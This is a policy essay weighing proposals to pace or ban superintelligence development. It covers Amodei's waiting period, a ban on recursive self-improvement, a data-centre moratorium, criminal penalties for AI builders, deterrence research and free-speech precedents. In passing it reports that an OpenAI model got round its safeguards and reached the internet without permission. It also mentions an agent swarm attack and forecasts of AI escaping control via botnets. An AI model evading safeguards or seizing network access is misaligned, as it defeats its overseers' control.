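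OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, raised in steps as laboratories prove their safeguards. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports their warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI (one with the aims its developers intended) if it were far beyond human understanding. MIRI would agree with the warning, but Altman and Brockman conclude that superintelligence should arrive gradually.

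### How much a wait would slow things down

During the wait, researchers could go on using the previous model, so a company would lose only the extra speed that the new one offers. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did. A wait of W days then delays the next generation by

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

days, as long as the company cannot finish that generation before the wait is over. If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 90-day wait costs 30 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait costs 81 days, during which the company might otherwise have built several more generations. The rule would therefore cost little while AI is only a useful assistant, and a good deal once AI does most of the research.

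A waiting period suits Amodei's view that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. What he calls full recursive self-improvement is the other extreme, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A waiting period slows companies down as they approach that extreme and doesn't affect the mundane work. It would still need a definition of "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

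### A ban on one kind of research

Representative Greg Casar would forbid the dangerous end of that range with a "skinny bill" prohibiting recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until we have better control on the situation", as he put it in the interview that Reason cites. He thought the bill might attract Republican support. He had posted "Ban RSI" on X a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of help from AI.

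A narrow ban would allow far more than the Sanders–Casar bill, which also pauses development above a compute limit. Companies could keep selling chatbots and training larger models, as long as people did the research. But it would be hard to decide how much help from AI is too much. A strict version would outlaw the mundane work that Amodei describes, while a loose one might permit a lab where people only approve the models' proposals. Casar has not published a separate text that settles this.

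Casar's ban would also last longer than Amodei's wait, which would end after 90 days unless the agency extended it. A company could then use its new model even if nobody had learned anything in the meantime. Casar says his bill would keep the work illegal until people had better control of AI.

### Stopping the buildings

The data centre moratorium bill of March 2026 would slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power. According to the text published by the U.S. Senate, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

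One condition is that the federal government approve AI products as safe and effective before their release. The others include:

- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and a share of its profits for the public;
- no increase in consumers' electricity bills, no harm to the environment and no subsidies;
- a right for local communities to refuse a data centre, and union jobs for those who build and run it.

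Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who announced it with him, spoke of electricity prices, sexual deepfakes and the surveillance of Americans as well as existential harm. Such concerns are a large part of why data centres are unpopular, and more than 100 American communities had already adopted moratoriums of their own. But covering so many concerns makes the bill a poor fit for the danger of superintelligence, because even if researchers solved the control problem, the moratorium would continue until Congress had also dealt with wages and electricity bills.

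Companies could meanwhile keep training models in the data centres they already have. The bill's safety review would apply only when a product is released, so a company could use a dangerous model privately to build the next one. Amodei's plan covers internal use from the start.

### Why they would not stop altogether

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

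He also thinks the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety. Nick Bostrom would also save most of the delay for when researchers have a powerful system to test.

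Amodei's own forecasts leave little time for this. After the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Olle Häggström thinks the plan is hopelessly weak. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the 50 to 85, because Anthropic has so far imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before AI can escape control, waiting 14 days for each would delay disaster by at most 84 days.

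By the same calculation, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would amount to a delay of 12 to 18 months. That is about the year or two he says would make a difference, although the gain would be smaller because the older models would keep working. It is also longer than American companies' lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months, so he also wants tighter controls on chip exports.

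Häggström's comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing about the canyon by getting closer. Amodei thinks researchers learn more from each generation of models about what can go wrong and how to prevent it. He may be right about the next generation or two but wrong about a system that could overpower its developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful work will make AI safe but hardly argues for it. This is the main weakness of the case for pacing, since extra time is useful only if people can solve the problem in that time.

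### The charge of regulatory capture

The plan also has critics who want less regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over its own regulation and uses it for private advantage, for example to keep out competitors. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had already asked in September why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm, instead of official approvals.

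Others had been suspicious of Anthropic since it called for a pause mechanism in June. Scientific American pointed out that the call came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

Amodei answers the question about permission by saying that only a law can bind every company. His proposals also lack some features that a company seeking regulatory capture would want. They would exempt the smallest competitors. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without any federal law to replace them.

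He agrees with Sacks that liability should remain but disagrees that it is enough. A court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to sue. Few companies could pay for the damage done by the botnet that Amodei describes.

These replies address the crudest form of the charge. Even if Amodei is sincere, a rule that slows every frontier company equally still tends to preserve their order, which benefits whoever is ahead, and a challenger would have to pay for audits and evaluators just as it caught up. Investors did not seem to expect caution to hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day he announced that its next model would be late.

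### Who says when it is safe, and what promises are worth

Prohibitionists expect the people in charge of a conditional ban to declare its conditions met too early. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that even an international safety laboratory would do this. A national regulator would face companies with billions of dollars at stake in each decision. In the United States, the regulator would probably also answer to the president, and Trump has presented superintelligence as a contest to win.

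The danger is real, but a total ban has it too, because a later Congress could repeal the ban at any time without showing that anything had become safer. A rule with written conditions at least requires officials to explain why they think the conditions have been met.

Prohibitionists have firmer evidence that companies abandon voluntary promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally if its models outpaced its safeguards, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

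Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced new voluntary measures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

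These steps put the companies at some competitive disadvantage, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose. Häggström argues that anyone who might be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants the companies to stop unilaterally and tell the public why. Amodei will not go that far unless a law also binds his rivals.

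## The case for imprisoning people who build prohibited AI

Some campaigners want individuals to face criminal penalties because companies have already broken voluntary promises to slow down. They argue that a company can pay a fine but cannot go to prison, and that people who knowingly risk everyone's lives deserve punishment. They add that people already go to prison for creating comparable dangers, and that a criminal ban would deter potential recruits even if a few people evaded it.

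### Fines as a cost of business

Several of the companies that build frontier AI are worth more than $1 trillion, so a fine that would ruin an ordinary business may not change their plans. For a company worth $3 trillion with a turnover of $300 billion a year, the largest single fine in ControlAI's draft, 10 per cent of turnover, would be $30 billion. If the directors expect superintelligence to raise the company's value by 10 per cent, or $300 billion, the project would be profitable even if a fine were certain. The shareholders would bear the fine, and the people who approved the project might keep their bonuses.

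A prison sentence punishes the person who made the decision. The antitrust division of the US Justice Department prosecutes managers as well as companies for fixing prices. Its officials often quote an executive who told one of them that his company could take care of him as long as only money was at stake, but could do nothing for him once they talked about his liberty. The officials also describe cartels that fixed prices abroad but not in the United States, because the members feared jail there. Prosecutors have an interest in telling such stories, but it is easy to believe that a rich manager would pay almost anything to stay out of prison.

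However, both AI bills include penalties beyond fines. The American bill would dissolve the company, and the British draft would confiscate the model, the chips and the research records. A company that loses all of these has no gain left to offset the fine, so in principle the penalties on companies could be enough.

Governments hesitate to destroy large employers. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron affair. The firm collapsed, tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Imprisoning three executives is a more believable threat than closing a company with 50,000 staff, because it does much less harm to bystanders.

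But prosecutors don't often carry out that threat either. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which American prosecutors settled criminal cases with companies. In about two-thirds of them, prosecutors charged no individual.

### Knowing the risk and taking it

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. All three have continued to build more capable models. To supporters of prison sentences this looks like recklessness, because the executives have acknowledged the danger themselves and the people exposed to it never agreed.

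In a world of 8.25 billion people, someone who raises the chance of human extinction by even one in a million causes 8,250 expected deaths.

Criminal law punishes people for creating risks even when no harm results. A drunk driver can go to jail without having hit anyone, but sentences for such crimes are usually short. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states have partly copied, recklessly putting another person in danger of death is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Its drafters were thinking of danger to one person or a few, and a much longer sentence for endangering everybody would be consistent with their reasoning.

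Amodei could reply that he is making the world safer. He thinks others would build powerful AI if Anthropic stopped, and a careful company at the frontier makes a good outcome more likely. If he is right, the risk he takes may be justifiable, in which case it would not be reckless under American law. But the public has not consented to that risk, which is also Häggström's objection to Bostrom's comparison with surgery. Amodei's belief is also convenient for any developer, and the companies cannot all be more careful than their rivals.

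An engineer might say that if she resigned, someone else would take her job, and Yudkowsky says much the same about the head of Google DeepMind. Courts do not accept this as an excuse. For example, a getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting. But a person whose replacement would do identical work barely changes the risk, so the argument from blame is strongest against the people who founded the companies and set their pace, and fairly weak against most of the staff.

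The argument also applies most strongly to people who are candid about the danger. Under the ordinary American definition of recklessness, an executive who sincerely warns the public creates evidence against himself, while a colleague who does the same work but has never taken the danger seriously may be innocent. The wider definition in ControlAI's draft avoids this problem, but a law that uses it cannot be justified by claiming that every offender knew the danger.

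### Crimes that already carry such sentences

Sanders and Casar justify their 20-year maximum prison sentence by comparing it with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite chemical weapons as a dangerous technology that governments have already banned. Legislators have also threatened scientists with long prison sentences for cloning people, which nobody is credibly known to have done.

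In the U.S. Code, nuclear offences are in Title 42 (*The Public Health and Welfare*), and biological and chemical weapons offences are in Title 18 (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*).

| Offence | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Taking part in developing an atomic weapon (US) | 25 years to life; life if someone dies |
| Building or possessing a nuclear reactor or enrichment plant without a licence (US) | Up to 10 years; up to life if meant to harm the US or help a foreign country |
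| Helping a foreign terrorist power's programme for weapons of mass destruction (US) | Up to 20 years |
| Developing or possessing a biological weapon (US) | Any term up to life |
| Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful reason (US) | Up to 10 years |
| Developing or possessing a chemical weapon (US) | Any term of years; life or the death penalty if someone dies |
| Placing a cloned embryo in a woman (UK) | Up to 10 years |
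| Trying to bring about the birth of a cloned child (France) | Up to 30 years; life for joining a group that prepares it |

The closest match to the AI bill's prison term is the 20-year maximum in the U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* (2018), which applies to people who support a terrorist power. In the sponsors' view, someone who built a superintelligence would be at least as dangerous, so 20 years is not disproportionate.

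The American bill's penalty looks harsher for precursors. A model that can automate AI research is more like an enrichment plant than a bomb, because its main danger is what it could help someone make. The usual maximum sentence for an unlicensed plant is ten years, and the owner can avoid the offence by getting a licence. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* compares the legal taboo the bill would create with the one on enriched uranium, but power companies buy enriched uranium under licence every year, and the bill offers no licence for a model with a precursor trait.

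The older weapons laws also require prosecutors to prove more. The atomic, biological and chemical offences in the U.S. Code apply only to people who act "knowingly", while the AI bills would also cover recklessness. The biological law depends on purpose as well, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine, and Congress declared when it passed the law that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. A peaceful purpose would be no defence under the AI bills.

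The chemical law comes closer to a total prohibition. Under the U.S. Code, authorised officials may keep or transfer a chemical weapon, but the exemption does not extend to developing one. The law is so broad that federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had smeared irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond received six years in prison. In 2014, after Bond had spent years fighting the conviction, the Supreme Court threw it out, finding that Congress had not meant the law for such cases.

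The cloning bans are better evidence that legislators will outlaw a technology before it exists, but they are less useful as evidence about danger because one cloned child threatens nobody else. Britain's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime to place an embryo in a woman if it was created by any method other than fertilisation. The ban moved into the general law on fertility treatment in 2009, and the maximum sentence remained ten years in prison. Scientists could still clone embryos for research if they had a licence and did not implant them.

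France went further in 2004 by creating a category of "crimes against the human species", according to the Paris hospital authority AP-HP's *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004* (2005). The maximum fine is €7.5 million, and a court can dissolve a company that takes part. As in the American AI bill, the offence does not depend on success. French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code* translates the offence as an intervention "with the aim of" creating a child genetically identical to another person.

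Given these statutes, it is hard to call a 20-year sentence for scientists unprecedented. The statutes are much weaker evidence that such sentences deter people, because few people have ever tried to build an atomic bomb at home or clone a child, and those who did not try may have had reasons other than the threat of prison.

### Shame, recruitment and the case of He Jiankui

Most researchers like to publish their work, tell their friends about it and think that it does some good. Supporters of a ban argue that making the work a crime would take all of this away. A secret laboratory might still recruit a few people, but it could not advertise, its staff could not list the job on a CV, and talented graduates would have plenty of legal work to choose from. On this view, a ban could slow AI development considerably even if the police caught almost nobody.

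The closest thing to a test is the prosecution of He Jiankui, a biologist who announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), his team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, and altered the embryos' DNA to try to make the children immune. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies. The team had forged the certificate of ethical review.

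In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that a colleague, Zhang Renli, got two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Another, Qin Jinzhou, got an 18-month suspended sentence. All three had pleaded guilty.

He Jiankui was charged with practising medicine illegally after he implanted edited embryos. Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting such embryos since 2003, but the criminal code had no specific offence until 2021, when the government added one with a maximum sentence of seven years. The rule he broke therefore had no clear criminal penalty, and supporters of prison terms can fairly say that a real threat of prison might have stopped him.

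No other scientist has publicly announced the birth of a gene-edited baby since the trial. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but the Russian health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead.

The prison sentences may have done little to deter other scientists. Scientists around the world had condemned the experiment within days, a year before the verdict. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually have embryos screened, so few of them need editing. In the United States, the main barrier is a clause in the yearly spending law, not a criminal offence aimed at scientists. The clause stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to implant edited embryos, and no American laboratory has announced an edited baby either.

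He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and was soon running a laboratory again, this time for gene therapy. Research on embryos also continued, because most of the rules forbid starting a pregnancy but allow laboratory work. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes experiments with base editing, a newer technique that often works better than earlier Crispr methods and may make embryo engineering possible. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* shows a University of Cambridge laboratory using the same technique. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that by September 2026 a New York company, Origin Genomics, was openly trying to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

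The taboo appears to have delayed births of gene-edited babies without stopping the science that could one day make them routine. This is a reasonable compromise for embryos, since an edited embryo in a dish harms nobody. A similar compromise on AI would not satisfy people who want to ban superintelligence, because they think the danger begins in the laboratory.

The example of He Jiankui did not make everyone in his field careful, either. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that a leading Chinese medical university is investigating the death of a young girl in an experiment meant to treat a patient, not to alter an embryo. Qiu (2026) argues in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that regulation alone will not fix the conditions behind such deaths.

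A law can also change behaviour with hardly any penalty. The economist Patricia Funk (*Is There an Expressive Function of Law?*, 2007) studied Swiss cantons where voting was compulsory but the fine for not voting was only about a dollar. When cantons abolished the duty, turnout fell noticeably. This supports the idea that people care about what the law requires, but it also suggests that a ban on superintelligence might discourage recruits without threatening them with 20 years in prison.

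Shame works best when most people in a profession already agree with the rule. Biologists largely agreed about edited babies, but AI researchers are divided about superintelligence, and those who build frontier models have high pay and prestige. A ban might change their minds over time, or they might come to see it the way many Americans saw the prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s.

### How much a long sentence deters

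The effect of a threat depends on how likely it is as well as how severe. A simple way to combine the two is

expected sentence = chance of punishment × length of sentence

A 20-year sentence with a 2 per cent chance of being imposed amounts to an expected 0.4 years in prison. A two-year sentence with a 50 per cent chance amounts to one year, so the milder law's expected penalty is two and a half times as large.

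People do not really weigh prison like this. Most care more about next year than about a year in the distant future, and much of the harm comes from the conviction itself, which can end a career however short the sentence. Either adjustment widens the gap:

| How the person weighs prison | 2% chance of 20 years | 50% chance of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.4 years | 1 year |
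| Each year counts a tenth less than the one before | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Conviction alone is as bad as five extra years in prison | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Other mental habits work in the opposite direction. People often give small chances too much weight, which is why they buy lottery tickets, and a parent of young children might see 20 years in prison as far more than ten times as bad as two. Some people treat a 2 per cent chance as zero. Others never learn what the penalty is, though that seems unlikely among AI researchers after a public fight over the law.

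A company could also pay its staff to risk prison. If a researcher would accept $5 million for each expected year in prison, a 2 per cent chance of 20 years would cost the employer $2 million. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. But if the chance of conviction were 50 per cent, few people with other job offers would take the risk at any price.

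Research on ordinary crime supports the emphasis on certainty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the chance of getting caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents much crime. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary similarly found good evidence that more police reduce crime and weaker evidence that longer sentences do.

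Offenders in Florida face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, because they move from juvenile to adult courts. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2017), one of the cleaner studies of deterrence, found that offending fell by only about 2 per cent at that age.

Harsher sentences do sometimes deter crime. Under California's "three strikes" law of 1994, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for another felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) estimated that the law cut arrests in this group by 17 to 20 per cent. These people knew the courts well and had good reason to think they might end up there again.

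AI researchers differ from teenagers in Florida in that they are older, plan ahead and could earn a good living legally. Criminologists have long suspected that such people would be easier to deter, but the evidence is less encouraging. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes and compared their views with their homes' compliance. They found limited support for the idea that fear of detection improved compliance, and none for the idea that the severity of punishment did.

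In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, Paternoster and Simpson (1996) gave business students and executives imaginary cases of price-fixing, bribery and similar offences, and asked how likely they would be to take part. Those who thought an act was seriously wrong mostly refused regardless of the penalty. The threat of punishment had more effect on people with weaker moral objections. If AI researchers behave the same way, the threat of prison would have the most effect on those who see nothing wrong with building superintelligence. But people offered a large bonus may not act as they say they would in an imaginary case.

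Fines can also work better than their size suggests. Gray and Scholz (1993), in *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, studied safety inspections at several thousand American factories. When an inspection led to a penalty, injuries fell by about 22 per cent over the next few years, although the penalties were usually small. This was probably because the inspection made managers pay attention to a problem they had neglected. This effect would help against careless developers, but much less against a company that had decided to build superintelligence.

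*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled the research on corporate crime and found the best results where regulators combined several measures, including regular inspections and advice to companies. Punishment alone had little consistent effect. For AI, this suggests that the two-year sentences for hiding information or obstructing inspectors in ControlAI's draft could deter more people than its life sentence. A prosecutor can prove that a record is missing far more easily than that an engineer was reckless about superintelligence. But an inspector has to be looking for that record, and a developer working in secret may never be inspected.

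## The case against prosecuting AI workers

Many people who would accept a ban on superintelligence still object to imprisoning the researchers who break it. Some of their objections are about justice, because a researcher might not know that the work was a crime, might mean no harm and might have no say in the project. Others are about free speech, or the chance that frightened staff would hide the dangers the ban is meant to prevent.

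### Knowing in advance what is a crime

American courts will not enforce a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can choose for themselves whom to charge. Judges derive this rule, called the void-for-vagueness doctrine, from the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court used the vagueness doctrine to strike down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. To apply that part of the law, judges had to imagine a typical instance of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to laws under which a jury decides whether something the defendant actually did was risky.

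The American AI bill would raise both kinds of question. A jury can observe a model breaking into a computer, but it would have to guess whether some other trait "could lead to" superintelligence, which is the bill's test for a precursor, according to Reason. A judge might uphold the bill by limiting it to the six traits it lists. The Supreme Court did something similar in 2010, when it limited a fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks.

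Supporters of a ban can reply that people who choose to work close to what the law forbids should bear some of the uncertainty about where the limit is. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1952, after a lorry carrying an inflammable chemical exploded in New York's Holland Tunnel. The rule required drivers to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable", and the Court thought that was clear enough for a haulage company. Internet Library describes a case in which an Ohio court also rejected a claim of vagueness, this time about export rules for encryption programs.

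Europe's equivalent is Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment for anything that was not a crime at the time. The European Court of Human Rights interprets it to mean that people must be able to foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, which acts will make them guilty. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold vitamin C and antiseptics that French law reserved for pharmacists. He lost even though the legal definition of a medicine was unclear, because the judges expected a professional to take legal advice. The court would be unlikely to accept a claim of unclear law from an AI company with its own lawyers, but it might be more receptive to an engineer without one.

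British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for breaching the Convention. They can only interpret it generously or declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to change it, so clear drafting matters more in Britain. ControlAI's draft would let ministers publish tests and thresholds for deciding when a model has materially improved in a forbidden skill, but a court could treat the results only as evidence, not conclusive proof, so a company could keep its model below every published threshold and still be prosecuted. Parliament could fix this by adding a procedure, missing from the draft, that lets developers ask for a binding ruling before they start, as taxpayers in many countries can.

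### Guilt without intent or harm

Most serious crimes require a result, such as a death. Others punish people for creating a risk, and lawyers divide these into two kinds. In concrete endangerment, the prosecution must show that the defendant put someone in danger, for instance by throwing bricks off a bridge over a busy road. In abstract endangerment, the law forbids a type of act because it is usually dangerous, so a drunk driver on an empty road at 4 a.m. is still guilty. The AI bills' precursor offences are abstract endangerment, but they are further from the harm than drunk driving is, because the defendant has built something that might help to produce something else, which might then kill people.

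In *Overcriminalization* (2008), the legal philosopher Douglas Husak accepts laws that make it a crime to risk causing harm, on four conditions. The risk must be substantial, the law must reduce it, the state must be entitled to forbid causing the same harm on purpose, and the offender must be to some degree to blame for the ultimate harm.

The risk from AI could be serious enough to justify criminal penalties even if catastrophe is unlikely, because a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is far worse than the risks for which drivers are imprisoned. But Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument weakens the case for a national law. They argue that stopping work in one country only moves it elsewhere, and if they are right, such a law would imprison people without making anyone safer. They could answer that national laws are steps towards a treaty, but then the first engineer imprisoned would be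 there largely to encourage other governments, which is a poor reason to punish someone.

Husak's last condition is easier to meet for some AI workers than for others. An executive who believes the danger is real and carries on is plainly to blame for taking the risk. It is harder to blame an engineer who has read the arguments and honestly thinks them wrong, and harder still to blame one who never thought about them. ControlAI's recklessness clause could cover all three. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart defended punishing people for thoughtlessness if they were capable of taking care, while Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that nobody deserves punishment for a risk they did not notice. Legislators generally side with Hart, but they tend to reserve long sentences for cases in which someone dies. In England, the maximum sentence for dangerous driving is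 two years if nobody is hurt and life if the driver kills someone.

Prohibitionists have a good reply to this. A court can wait to see whether a dangerous driver hits anybody, but no court would exist after human extinction, so the law can punish this risk only before the harm occurs. That justifies making the act a crime, but not necessarily a life sentence for someone who failed to consider the risk.

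### Who answers for work that thousands share

Hundreds or thousands of people work on a frontier model, and most contribute a small part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Because everyone can point to somebody else, either nobody is held responsible for the result or the wrong person is. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm, even if its own effect is too small to notice. His argument is persuasive as a view about morality, but a prosecutor couldn't use it to decide which contributors to charge.

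Prosecutions over misconduct at Volkswagen and Boeing suggest that a broad law would not necessarily catch the people with the most power. In 2017 an American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who had helped design software to cheat on emissions tests, to 40 months in prison, although he had pleaded guilty and cooperated. American prosecutors charged the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, the following year, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the only person American prosecutors charged was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

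Under American food and drug law, prosecution starts with senior executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees because rats had got into a warehouse in Baltimore. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to, not that he intended any harm. His fine was $250. Strict rules like this are tolerable when the penalties are small, but much less so when the maximum sentence is 20 years.

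Britain wrote a narrower offence after the 2008 financial crisis. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can get up to seven years in prison, but only if the manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than a reasonable person in that job would. The offence does not cover junior staff at all. An AI law on the same lines could drop the requirement that the disaster has happened and keep the rest:

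| Role | Power to stop the project | Likely knowledge of its aim | Fair treatment under such a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director or chief executive | Full | Full | Criminal liability |
| Research leader who approves the training run | Considerable | Full | Criminal liability for knowing breaches |
| Engineer on one component | Little, except by leaving or reporting | Partial or full | Loss of the right to work in the field |
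| Data labeller or technician | None | Often none | None, unless they help to conceal the work |

Prosecutors would object to sparing the engineers, because they rely on the threat of prison to make junior staff testify against their bosses. They could still use that threat if the law punished engineers with prison for lying or destroying records, as ControlAI's draft does. Directors could also deliberately avoid learning what their laboratory was doing, so the law would have to make them responsible for finding out.

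### When code and research count as speech

Training a model is conduct, so a company charged with it could not easily plead freedom of speech, but someone charged with publishing an algorithm would have a stronger claim. Some prohibitionists want to ban such publication too, because better algorithms make dangerous AI cheaper to build. One proposal would extend export controls so that researchers needed a licence to publish. The American government tried to control encryption this way in the 1990s.

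As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" his paper, his program or his plain-English instructions, though they later dropped the claim about the paper. Later rules counted posting a program on the internet as an export if foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one.

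They reasoned that people write source code (a program in a form that humans can read) partly to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The First Amendment still protected the code even though a computer could run it after translation. The licence was therefore a "prior restraint", meaning that the speaker needed official permission first, and American courts distrust this more than almost any other limit on speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever publication seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the case to the president, and no court could review the result.

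The dissenting judge thought that most people wanted encryption code for what it did, and that exporting it was more like shipping a tool than giving a lecture. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. The ruling isn't binding today because the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 for rehearing by a larger panel, according to *Bernstein v. United States*. The government relaxed its rules before that panel ruled.

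Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export the printed chapter of his textbook that contained such code, but said that an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed with the judges in Bernstein's case that source code is protected speech. But because code also makes computers perform tasks, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that requires the government to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce it directly. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back without deciding whether it did so here. A government defending limits on AI research could point to the break-ins of 2026 as real harm, but the risk of extinction would be harder to prove.

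*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, is the closest precedent for suppressing an article because it might contribute to a catastrophe. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, who said he had used only public sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren stopped publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement.

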